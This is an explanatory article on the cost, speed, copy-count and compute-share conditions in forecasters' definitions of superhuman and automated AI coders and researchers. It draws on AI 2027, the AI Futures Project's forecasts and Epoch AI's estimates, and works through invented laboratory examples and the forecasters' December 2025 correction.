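# Cost, speed and compute-budget conditions in definitions of superhuman AI coders and researchers

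## What it means for an AI worker to be cheap, fast and numerous

Engineers and researchers at AI companies build new AI systems, and AI now does a growing share of that work. Forecasters, AI companies and survey designers have defined milestones for when AI can do all of the work, or all of the coding. Most of these definitions require the AI to work as well as particular people, such as a company's programmers or its best researcher. Many also require it to cost no more than a person, work faster than one, run in large numbers, or use no more than a set share of the company's computing power.

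A definition's resource standard can determine whether an AI meets it. Suppose two AIs write equally good code, but one costs $20 for the work that a human engineer does in an hour and the other costs $2,000. Both meet a definition based on skill alone, but only the first meets one that also requires the AI to cost less than the engineer. Two forecasters using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact about the second AI and still disagree about whether the milestone has been reached.

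*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that matches a company's best engineer while being much faster and cheaper. Jurkovic's best guess was that the first systems with the necessary skill would be prohibitively expensive, and that their costs would have to fall by a factor of 10 to 100 before an hour of their work cost less than an engineer's. Jurkovic also thought it plausible that developers would keep running costs low throughout, so that the first capable systems would already be cheap.

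### Tokens, chips and the cost of an hour's work

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing each token requires calculation on specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and companies charge for their models by the million tokens. An AI worker, or agent, is a model that runs in a loop, reading files, writing code, running it, reading the result and trying again. The cost of a task is roughly the number of tokens the agent reads and writes multiplied by the price per token.

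In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI compared the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-5 with the cost of a software engineer. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. At $10 per million tokens, that comes to $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 in an hour. The cost ratio is the AI's cost for a task divided by a person's cost for the same task, so here it is between 0.01 and 0.2. A ratio of about one is called cost parity. The comparison makes sense only for tasks the AI can do, and Epoch AI noted that there were many tasks GPT-5 could not have finished with any amount of computing.

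A company that runs its own models doesn't pay token prices, but running them takes chips it could use for other work. Inference compute is the computing power used to run trained models, including as coders or researchers. Experiment compute is the computing power used for the training runs and tests through which researchers learn what works. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches a typical month at a leading company. One big training run uses most of the chips, and several research teams share the rest. Each team does one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to debug its code. Ideas that succeed are tested at larger scales until they become part of the big run. While one team is writing code, the chips are running another team's experiments.

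A company like that has few idle chips to give to AI workers, so some definitions set a compute share, the fraction of the company's computing power that may go to running them. Researchers already differ greatly in how much computing power they use. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was spending more than $600 a day in computing costs on AI agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

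The number of AI workers that a given share can support follows from a simple division:

Human-speed copies = compute share × total compute ÷ compute per human-speed copy

A human-speed copy is one running AI worker that does an hour of a person's work in an hour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a similar formula. They multiply the company's inference compute by the quality of its algorithms and divide by the compute that one AI researcher needs. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which the formula above represents as less compute per copy.

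The division gives a very rough answer for a real company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and devoted about 44% of them to inference. It combined this with usage statistics to arrive at about 19 trillion tokens a day. Deciding how many tokens make up a worker's day was harder. One approach assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which gives about 80 million workers. Another uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for tasks timed by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from how much computing one worker takes, since the range for the chips themselves was only 800,000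 to 1.4 million.

The second formula turns chips into money:

Cost per hour of human-equivalent work = compute per human-speed copy × price of compute

For a company that rents its chips, the price of compute is the rental rate. The rental rate is also a reasonable estimate for a company that owns its chips, and Whitfill and Wu use it that way. They argue that owning and renting should cost about the same in a competitive market, although they add that Nvidia's dominance makes this market far from competitive.

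### An invented laboratory with two AI systems

The following laboratory is invented, with round numbers. It has 500,000 GPUs, each costing $2 an hour. Its 1,000 engineers each work 2,000 hours a year and cost $500 an hour, including benefits and overheads. It also has two equally skilled AI systems. System A needs 10 GPUs to run one copy at human speed, and System B needs 1,000. B might be a weaker model that reaches A's standard by making many attempts at each task and keeping the best one.

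| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per human-speed copy | 10 | 1,000 |
| Cost per hour of human-equivalent work | $20 | $2,000 |
| Cost ratio, against an engineer at $500 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Copies on 5% of the lab's compute | 2,500 | 25 |
| Compute share needed for 1,000 copies | 2% | 200% |

The lab can run 2,500 copies of A or 25 copies of B on 5% of its compute (25,000 GPUs). Replacing all 1,000 engineers with copies of B would take a million GPUs, twice as many as the lab owns.

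B is much further from meeting the compute-budget condition than from matching an engineer's cost. It costs four times as much as an engineer, so its cost would have to fall fourfold to reach parity. Running 1,000 copies on 5% of the lab's compute would require a fortyfold reduction, from 1,000 GPUs per copy to 25. The requirements differ because 5% of the lab's GPUs cost $50,000 an hour, while 1,000 engineers cost $500,000 per hour of work. If the lab had ten times as many GPUs and the same staff, the two conditions would be equally strict, and with even more GPUs, cost parity would be harder to meet. Which condition is stricter therefore depends on how many GPUs a lab has per engineer, as well as on the AI.

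Lifland and Jurkovic also use a work year of 2,000 hours, but a chip can run for all 8,760 hours of the year. Running without a break, 25 copies of B would work 219,000 hours a year, about as many as 110 engineers. The 2,500 copies of A would work the same hours as 10,950 engineers. The figures in the table are for copies running at one moment, so they leave out this advantage. A definition that counted hours worked over a year would be about 4.4 times easier to meet.

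### How long an expensive system stays expensive

The cost of running AI at a given level of skill has been falling quickly, at rates that vary a great deal from one measurement to another. If the fall continues at a steady rate, the wait until a system meets a condition is:

Waiting time in years = log(shortfall) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

The shortfall is the factor by which the system misses the condition, and the yearly fall is the factor by which its cost drops each year. Lifland and Jurkovic do the same calculation in a correction they added to their forecast in December 2025.

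Suppose B's cost falls tenfold a year, again an invented figure. B reaches cost parity after log(4) ÷ log(10) = 0.6 years, about seven months. It can supply 1,000 copies on 5% of the compute after log(40) ÷ log(10) = 1.6 years, about 19 months. If the cost falls threefold a year instead, these times become about 15 and 40 months.

Because the delay grows logarithmically, making a condition ten times stricter adds the same amount of time however strict it was before. It adds one year if costs fall tenfold a year, and about two years if they fall threefold. At those rates, the difference between a first capable system that is 10 times too expensive and one that is 100 times too expensive moves the date of the milestone by only a year or two.

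The formula also leaves out growth in the lab's stock of GPUs. Buying more GPUs brings the second condition closer, since 5% of a larger stock is more chips, but doesn't affect cost parity unless the price of a GPU-hour changes. If the lab's stock doubled and costs fell tenfold every year, it could run 1,000 copies of B on 5% of its compute after about 15 months instead of 19.

### Why speed and number are not interchangeable

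An AI worker's serial speed is how quickly it finishes a task compared with a person. Lifland and Jurkovic measure the time a task takes rather than how quickly the AI writes, so an agent that types very fast but makes many false starts may be no faster than a person. The number of parallel copies is the number of AI workers running at the same time.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) defines serial and parallel uplift separately. A serial uplift of 10 means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything ten times as fast, while a parallel uplift of 10 means it is as useful as having ten times as many researchers. The two would be equal if only total hours of work mattered.

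The AI safety organisation Redwood Research uses that simpler count in its essay *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* The essay supposes that, around the time AI research becomes fully automatic, a company can run 20,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed, and multiplies the two to get the labour of 1 million people. The fiftyfold speed is the product of four factors, rounded down from 60: 3 for working all hours without tiring, 5 for direct speed, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for adjusting the computing power as the work requires and handing parts of it to a cheaper, faster model. The essay also says that these AIs, unlike a million people, can combine 50 workers into one who thinks 50 times faster.

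The ability is valuable because people working in parallel can duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another. Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a discovery needs to be made only once. A second team that repeats the first team's research therefore adds almost nothing, whereas a second factory produces a second batch of goods. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for others. Trammell points out that engineers will not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many join, because someone has to find, install and test the improvements, probably several times.

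*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same difficulties of duplicated effort and valuable work that is hard to split up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls the resulting loss the "stepping on toes" effect. A single fast worker avoids much of this loss because it has nobody to coordinate with and finishes each step sooner.

Forecasters need an exchange rate to compare the speed of AI workers with their number. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, converts a gain in parallel coding labour (more coders) into an equivalent gain in serial coding labour (faster coders) by taking roughly its square root. A hundred times as many coders are therefore worth about as much as the original coders working ten times as fast.

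By this rule, the lab's 2,500 copies of A, which outnumber the engineers by 2.5 to 1, are worth only about 1.6 times as much as the engineers. The 25 copies of B are worth about 16% as much as the engineers, although there are only 2.5% as many of them. If the lab could instead run 250 copies of A on the same GPUs, each at ten times human speed, the hours of work would be unchanged, but the output would be about 3.2 times as valuable as that of the 2,500 copies. In practice, extra speed usually takes extra computing power, so the gain would be smaller.

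The exchange rate also affects how much a technical improvement is worth. If an agent needs only a tenth of the tokens for a task, it finishes in a tenth of the time and the number of copies stays the same. Lifland and Jurkovic count that as a hundredfold gain in parallel labour. A lower price per token instead lets the same budget run more copies. In one of their calculations, tokens become 30 times cheaper and each copy produces them twice as fast. Because each copy uses tokens at twice the rate, the budget covers 15 times as many copies rather than 30. The doubled speed counts fourfold, so the total gain is 15 × 4 = 60.

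The exponent of 1/2 is a convention, and the results are sensitive to it. A tenfold speed-up is equivalent to about 27 times as many workers if the exponent is 0.7, and about 316 times as many if it is 0.4. In their model, Whitfill and Wu apply a similar exponent to research effort as a whole and require only that it be at most 1.

Trammell doubts that any fixed exponent can hold for very large numbers of researchers, because it implies that enough of them could produce progress at any pace. Trammell argues instead that there is a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and that it rises as the tools for dividing and coordinating their work improve. AI workers may start with a higher ceiling than people, since new copies can share code and experiment records without years of training. But copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell proposes giving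 increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time, and says that researchers have barely studied this question.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that making coding 100 times faster would speed up research as a whole by much less, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next.

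### The kinds of condition

Definitions of the milestones combine a standard of skill or progress with one or more of the following conditions, or with none:

- Cost against wages: the AI must do a task for no more than a person would cost, or for some stated fraction of that.
- Compute share: the AI workers must fit within a stated fraction of the company's computing power.
- Copies: the company must be able to run a stated number of AI workers at once, usually a multiple of its human staff.
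- Speed: each AI worker must finish tasks a stated number of times faster than a person.
- An employer's preference: the company would rather use the AI than hire a person. There is no figure for cost, but an employer would take it into account.
- No resource condition: an AI that can do the work passes, whatever it costs to run.

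## The superhuman coder of AI 2027: 30 times as many, 30 times as fast, on 5% of compute

The definition of a superhuman coder (SC) combines a standard of skill with conditions on compute share, number of copies and speed. Forecasters introduced it in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds an SC in March 2027 and an AI far beyond human ability by the end of that year. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

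The definition comes from Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines forecast, which accompanies the AI 2027 scenario. An AI system is a superhuman coder (SC) if a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company doesn't have to actually run that many agents.

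### The definition clause by clause

Lifland and Jurkovic explain in a footnote that 5% of compute is roughly what they expected AI projects to use for automated research around the time they reached a superhuman coder. They took the projection from Dean (2025), *Compute Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario. Dean estimated that OpenAI used about 1% of its compute for this purpose in 2024, and projected that a leading company would use 3% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 6% throughout 2027. Dean expected the share to level off at 6% because adding more AI workers would leave the company with plenty of research labour but too little compute for experiments. In the same projection, the share for experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% at the end of 2027. Dean calls these figures a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

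The 5% is therefore a prediction about how companies will allocate compute, and has no special significance for how fast AI progresses. A company that gave 20% of its compute to AI coders might have a workforce as large and fast as the definition describes, but still not have a superhuman coder.

**Thirty agents per engineer.** Kokotajlo and Lifland repeat the definition in their takeoff forecast, with "researchers" in place of "research engineers", and clarify it in footnotes. They count the staff that the company would have had without research automation, because otherwise a company could meet the condition more easily by firing its engineers. They also allow one agent to consist of several copies of a model, for example when the copies all attempt the same task and the agent keeps the best result.

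*AI 2027* is inconsistent about how many copies of a model make up one AI coder. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model Agent-3 on 6% of its compute, and *AI 2027* counts these as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. That is four copies per coder, but a footnote gives about eight, which would make only 25,000 coders. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe 50,000 as about 30 times the number of researchers they expect OpenBrain to have in 2027, which implies about 1,700 researchers. With eight copies per coder, OpenBrain would have only 15 AI coders per researcher, half of what the definition requires.

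An SC must average **30 times the speed of the best engineer**, though it can be slower than this at some tasks. The requirement covers every area in which the company's researchers are expert. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that the SC must also be faster than other top coders whose skills complement those of the best one.

The milestone is harder to reach because it compares AI with the best engineer rather than an average one. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of about 3.25, which leaves a factor of about two for everything else, including coding.

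An SC has to be able to implement experiments, but it doesn't need research taste, which is the forecasters' term for the ability to think of experiments and decide which to run first. They still expected the first SC to have some research taste, although their estimates differ. The main text of the timelines forecast puts the first SC at or above the median researcher at a leading company, a footnote puts it at about the 80th percentile, and the takeoff forecast puts it at the 25th.

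### What the definition leaves open

The timelines forecast's definition doesn't mention time spent waiting for a program to compile or a training run to finish. Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude such waiting in a footnote to their version. Without the exclusion, the speed condition would often be impossible to meet. Suppose an engineer takes ten hours to implement an experiment, including two hours waiting for a test run on the company's chips. An AI that programs 30 times as fast finishes the other eight hours of work in 16 minutes, but the run still takes two hours, so the AI is only about 4.4 times as fast overall.

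The boundary is still hard to draw in practice. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe implementing an experiment as coding it up, running it and monitoring it, so some of the waiting is part of an SC's work.

It is also unclear how to measure 5% of a company's compute. Dean measures compute by processing performance, but memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, matters more for running a language model. The specialised chip that Dean expected companies to use in 2027 has the processing performance of 100 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 200. If compute is measured by processing performance, 5% of a company's compute could therefore run about twice as many agents on these chips as on H100s.

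Lifland later gave a more flexible definition in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP. Under this definition, a company has an SC if it would be indifferent between its AI workforce and a workforce made up of 30 copies of each of its human coders, all sped up 30 times and working without AI. This version compares the AI with the whole staff rather than the best engineer, and it compares what the two workforces can do overall, so a smaller number of faster agents could pass. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, at first took the definition to mean an AI that needs 30 times the numbers and 30 times the speed just to match the ordinary staff, which would be a far weaker milestone.

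### The superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland also apply the two factors of 30 to the milestones after the SC. Their superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do the job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments, 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers. It must also match other top researchers with different skills. The superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human researcher, must meet the same speed and number requirements. An AI that matched the best human researcher but ran at human speed would not be a SAR in the 2025 sense.

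Since coding is part of research, a company can't reach the SAR before the SC. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR, or very close to one.

Readers have disagreed about how much work the SAR has to cover. In a discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the forecasts, one critic was startled by the suggestion that a SAR must beat people at basically everything except vision, and asked for a list of the activities that count. The respondent conceded that this was fair and said the milestones are supposed to include everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to make AI better at AI research.

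### How the forecast priced the condition

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the superhuman coder will arrive in two ways. The simpler method extends the trend in AI's time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. A task counts only if the AI finishes it at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate when the time horizon will be long enough for an AI to do all of a company's coding, then add a median of 4 months (80% interval 0.5 to 30 months) for the AI to become 30 times faster and cheaper.

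They arrived at 4 months by roughly halving an estimate of 6.9 months. That estimate started from human cost and speed, but the agents in METR's tests were already cheaper and faster than people. On a typical task, the agents cost about a thirtieth as much as a person. On average, they were perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper and about 5 times faster.

### The cost rule for RE-Bench

The other method starts from RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering with tasks such as writing scripts to train models and making code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic treat the test as saturated when an AI averages 1.5 on five of its seven tasks. They estimate that the best person could score about that with eight hours for each task. The median person scored 0.66 in that time.

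A score of 1.5 counts only if the AI also meets a rule called human cost parity, which Lifland and Jurkovic took from the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey. The AI's compute may cost no more than a company would pay a person to do the same task equally well. The AI may make many attempts and keep the best one, as long as the whole procedure stays within that limit. This is allowed because the people who took RE-Bench could also check their scores as they worked.

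To calculate the limit for tests made up of separate questions, the survey's organisers first rank the questions by how much it would cost people to solve them. If the AI solves 60% of the questions, they add up the human cost of the cheapest 60%, regardless of which ones the AI solved. For each question the AI failed, they then add the cost of the most expensive question in that cheapest 60%.

Suppose a test has ten questions that would cost people $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000 to solve, and an AI solves six of them. The six cheapest cost $2,100 in total, and each of the four failures adds $600 to the AI's budget. The AI may spend up to $4,500 on the whole test, while people would need $5,500 to solve every question.

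This rule is much weaker than the SC's conditions. An AI that costs exactly as much as a person can saturate RE-Bench.

### Three estimates of the gap

After RE-Bench, the forecasters list seven gaps that AI must cross to become an SC, such as handling large codebases and working without ready-made tests. The AI has to work at human cost and speed until the sixth gap, which raises the requirement to 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated the size of the gaps, and so did two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

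| Forecaster | Cost and speed gap, median (months) | 80% interval (months) | Sum of the medians for all seven gaps (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6.9 | 1 to 48 | 42.5 |
| Jurkovic | 6 | 1 to 36 | 32.6 |
| FutureSearch | 13.5 | 4.5 to 36 | 74.6 |

These are months of progress at the 2024 rate, so closing the gaps takes less calendar time if AI speeds up research. For all three, cost and speed make up between a sixth and a fifth of the total.

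Lifland first estimated how fast the cost of a given level of performance falls. Epoch AI's price data showed a median fall of 50-fold a year. A comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RE-Bench suggested a fall of about tenfold in four months, or 1,000-fold a year, although Lifland thought the difference between them was unusually large. Lifland considered rates from 10-fold to 10,000-fold a year, so a 30-fold fall would take between 0.35 and 1.5 years.

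Lifland then considered whether speed would improve at the same time. On RE-Bench it did, because the newer model used fewer tokens. In Epoch AI's data, the price per token fell instead, and a 30-fold fall came with only about a twofold gain in speed. Lifland widened the range to 0.2 to 3 years to allow for this, and then to 0.1 to 4 years "for good measure".

The 6.9 months comes from that last range. The forecasters' model uses distributions whose median is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends, and the square root of 1 × 48 is 6.9. The range is a deliberately wide guess, so the figure is less precise than it looks.

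Jurkovic broadly agreed with this reasoning and added price comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini performed about as well on benchmarks as GPT-4 had around 18 months earlier. Jurkovic inferred a tenfold fall in price each year, but the quoted prices fell 200-fold for input and 100-fold for output, which is closer to tenfold every eight or nine months. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet half a year later at about a third of the cost, after allowing for the extra tokens it used, which does equate to a fall of about tenfold a year.

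If costs fall tenfold a year, a 30-fold fall takes about 18 months, three times Jurkovic's median of six months. The shorter estimate makes more sense given Jurkovic's view that the first systems with the necessary skill might already be cheap.

FutureSearch considered three readings of how far costs had to fall. If speed improves along with cost, a 30-fold fall is enough. If speed and cost have to improve separately, the gap is 30 × 30 = 900-fold. If the AI starts at human cost but is already five times as fast as a person, it needs only another sixfold gain in speed, so the gap is 6 × 30 = 180-fold. The table applies the waiting-time formula from the previous section to each reading, at the two rates FutureSearch discussed.

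| Reading | Fall needed | Wait at 10-fold a year | Wait at 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed improves along with cost | 30-fold | 18 months | 10 months |
| AI starts five times as fast as a person | 180-fold | 27 months | 16 months |
| Speed and cost improve separately | 900-fold | 35 months | 21 months |

FutureSearch calculated that the 30-fold fall would take 10.5 months at the faster rate. At the slower rate, the 180-fold fall would take about 29 months and the 900-fold fall about three years. It thought three years was too conservative, because AI agents would probably be faster than people to begin with. Its median of 13.5 months is close to the shortest of the three results.

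### The December 2025 correction

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note saying that Lifland's reasoning contained a mistake. Lifland had asked how long it would take AI to become 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper, but the definition requires it to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous.

Suppose an agent takes an hour and $100 of computing to do a task that also takes a person an hour. If it learns to do the task with a thirtieth of the tokens, the task takes two minutes and costs $3.33, so the agent is 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper per task. But it still uses $100 of computing per hour. A company that could afford to run 1,000 of these agents can still afford only 1,000, and the definition requires 30,000. The company can run that many only if the hourly cost also falls 30-fold, which would make each task 900 times cheaper than it was originally. FutureSearch's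 most demanding reading was therefore the closest to the definition.

The corrected calculation uses the exchange rate from the previous section, by which a gain in speed counts as its square in parallel labour. The system starts with one human-speed agent for each engineer, and the target is:

30 × 30² = 27,000 times the parallel labour

On the RE-Bench trend, agents need a tenth as many tokens every four months, which counts as a 100-fold gain in parallel labour, or a millionfold gain over a year:

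log(27,000) ÷ log(100³) = 0.74 years

On Epoch AI's price trend, each nine months brings 15 times as many copies, each twice as fast, which counts as a 60-fold gain:

log(27,000) ÷ log(60^(12/9)) = 1.87 years

These estimates are about 9 and 22 months. Both are longer than Lifland's original median of 6.9 months but well inside the original interval. Their geometric mean is about 14 months, close to FutureSearch's estimate.

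After 0.74 years on the RE-Bench trend, the company has one agent per engineer, working at 164 times human speed. After 1.87 years on the price trend, it has about 850 agents per engineer, each less than six times as fast as a person. Neither workforce has 30 agents per engineer at 30 times human speed, but both count as equivalent to an SC because the calculation allows speed to be exchanged for copies at a fixed rate.

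If the company couldn't make that exchange, the wait implied by the price trend would be much longer. Speed doubles every nine months, so a 30-fold gain takes about 3.7 years. Lifland thought an AI with an SC's skill could probably turn extra copies into speed by dividing its tasks among them, although this would have been difficult on the tests Epoch AI used.

### Testing the two invented systems

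The hypothetical laboratory from the previous section has 1,000 engineers, so it needs 30,000 agents working at 30 times human speed, which is equivalent to 900,000 human-speed copies. On 5% of its compute, the lab can run 2,500 human-speed copies of System A, or 1/360 of the number it needs, and 25 of System B, or 1/36,000.

If running costs fall tenfold a year and the lab buys no more GPUs, A becomes an SC after about 2.6 years and B after about 4.6. If costs fall threefold a year, A takes about 5.4 years and B about 9.5. At the tenfold rate, B takes seven months to match the cost of an engineer and then another four years to become an SC.

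The 900,000 copies amount to 900 for each engineer, while the corrected forecast has a target of 27,000 for the same workforce. The first figure counts only hours of work. The target is higher because it also includes the exchange rate, which makes an agent working 30 times as fast worth 900 ordinary ones.

System A shows how the two units are related. The lab can already run 2.5 copies of it per engineer, so A falls short of 27,000 by a factor of 10,800. The lab could close that gap with 10,800 times as many copies, or with the same number of copies working 104 times as fast. The definition requires 12 times as many copies, each working 30 times as fast, which is the same 360-fold shortfall as before. A forecaster who starts from 27,000 also has to measure progress in parallel labour, as Lifland and Jurkovic do. Combining 27,000 with an ordinary rate of price decline would overestimate the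 wait.

Counting hours of work also implies that an agent working 30 times as fast needs only 30 times the chips, which can make an SC look easier to run than it is. Dean calculated that 1,000 of the specialised chips expected in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Making each copy 30 times as fast therefore reduces the number of copies 440-fold. These figures are the two ends of Dean's range, and an agent that gains speed by using fewer tokens avoids this reduction.

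The same AI could also be an SC at one company and not at another, because companies differ in how much compute they have per engineer. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected OpenBrain to have about 10 million H100-equivalents in 2027, or roughly 6,000 per researcher, while the invented lab has 500 GPUs per engineer. At OpenBrain, System A would fall short by a factor of about 30 instead of 360.

### Criticism of the numbers

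The two thirties turn a vague requirement, "substantially more" agents than engineers, into a specific one. Other researchers have used the same pair. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite interviews from March 2024 in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of each colleague, working 30 times as fast. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, defines AI that can fully automate AI research, "for concreteness", as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. This speed condition differs from the SC's, because an AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a human might still take more than a thirtieth of the human's time to finish a task.

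In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous writer titotal criticises how the forecasters model progress towards the SC and takes the numbers in the milestone as given. The critique describes an SC as able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic use almost the same words to explain their 4-month adjustment, but the definition includes no condition on wages, and it implies a much larger saving.

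In the invented lab, 5% of the compute costs $50,000 an hour and has to supply the work of 900,000 engineers. That is less than six cents for an hour of human-equivalent work, about 1/9,000 of what an engineer costs. OpenBrain has more chips per researcher, so at the same prices it could afford about 67 cents an hour, or about 1/750 of what an engineer costs.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project reports that correcting the main error titotal found would have moved the median date for the SC back by about nine months. The error was in how the model phased in AI's speed-up of research, so correcting it did not change the estimates for cost and speed.

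## The automated coder and its successors: matching the staff within a compute budget

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder with an easier headline milestone, the automated coder (AC), which is an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. An AC must still run on 5% of the company's compute, but it doesn't have to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer or run as 30 times as many copies as the company has engineers.

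Suppose a leading AI company received an AI system today, removed all its human coders and gave the system 5% of the company's compute. The system is an automated coder (AC) if the company's work would then go as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI.

The definition sets no separate conditions on speed or number of copies, so a few very fast agents can pass as easily as many slow ones. The automated coder has to match the company's actual coders working without AI tools, rather than a staff of its best engineers.

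Setting the test in the present also fixes the size of the budget. Under a literal reading of the definition, an AC that arrives in 2030 has to do today's coding on 5% of today's chips. A company that owned ten times as many chips by then might be able to replace its coders with an AI that uses too many chips to pass this test.

### Budgets for researchers and other experts

The December 2025 version of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also drops the factors of 30, and it separates coding from research taste. A SAR must use 1% of the company's compute to match the research taste the company's researchers would have if each were as skilled as the best one. It must also qualify as an AC, using 5% of the compute for coding. The AI Futures Project says coding gets the larger share because companies currently spend more human labour on it than on thinking up and selecting experiments.

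The smaller budget comes with a high standard of skill. According to a reader's summary of the model, posted under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the research taste of the median researcher. The summary also describes a company's research taste as the average over its researchers, so running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher wouldn't help it meet the standard.

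The broadest milestone with a compute budget is the top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. There may not be enough chips to do all of these jobs at once, so the definition requires only that it could do any 10% of them with half the country's AI compute.

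| Milestone | What the AI must match | Compute allowed |
|---|---|---|
| AC | The company's coders, working without AI | 5% of the company's |
| SAR | Researchers who all have the best one's research taste; must also be an AC | 1% of the company's for research taste, 5% for coding |
| TED-AI | The people in any 10% of US remote jobs | 50% of US AI compute |

A TED-AI may use half of a country's AI compute, but that compute has to support a very large workforce. Suppose the United States had 50 million remote jobs and 20 million GPUs, both invented figures. A TED-AI would have to do 5 million jobs on 10 million GPUs, or two GPUs per job. In the invented laboratory from the earlier sections, an AC has 25,000 GPUs to replace 1,000 engineers, or 25 per engineer. On these figures, an AI could stay within the AC's compute budget while using 12.5 times as many GPUs per job as a TED-AI is allowed.

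### The two invented systems as automated coders

If they ran continuously on 5% of the laboratory's compute, the copies of System A would together work about 11 times as many hours a year as the laboratory's engineers, and the copies of System B would work about 11% as many.

If A has the skill to do all of the lab's coding, it is therefore already an AC, although it would need another 2.6 years to become a superhuman coder (SC) if costs fall tenfold a year. B falls short by a factor of about nine. Closing that gap takes 11 to 12 months if costs fall tenfold a year, and about two years if they fall threefold.

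These figures count only hours, while the definition depends on how fast the company's work would go. If the longer hours count as extra speed, B's 25 copies are equivalent to about 69% of the engineers under the AI Futures Model's square-root rule, and the lab would need only about twice as many copies for B to pass.

### The employer's choice

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes the AC as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses almost the same wording. Neither of these short descriptions mentions the 5%. In 2025, by contrast, even Kokotajlo and Lifland's one-line summary of the SC required it to run "cheaply enough to run lots of copies".

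Under the new wording, the company has to imagine giving up either its engineers or the AI. It might do best by keeping both, so the wording doesn't mean that the company would be better off without its engineers.

Suppose a coding project has 20 equal parts. An AI finishes 19 of them almost instantly, but takes as long over the last one as the engineers would take over the whole project. The AI alone is then about as fast as the engineers alone. But if the engineers do the last part and the AI does the rest, they finish the project about 20 times as fast as either could alone. A company with this AI would have an AC, but would still need its engineers to work at that speed.

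An employer making this choice would have to consider cost, because chips that are writing code can't run experiments or serve customers. Suppose the invented lab cares only about money. Its engineers cost $1 billion a year, and all of its chips, at $2 an hour, cost $8.76 billion. The lab would therefore devote up to 11.4% of its compute to an AI that could replace the engineers, more than twice what the formal definition allows.

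System B can pass one test months before the other. If its cost falls tenfold a year, B matches an engineer's hourly cost after seven months, and from then on the lab would choose B over its engineers. But at that point B would still need 11.4% of the lab's compute to supply the same hours of work. It doesn't fit within 5% until four or five months later.

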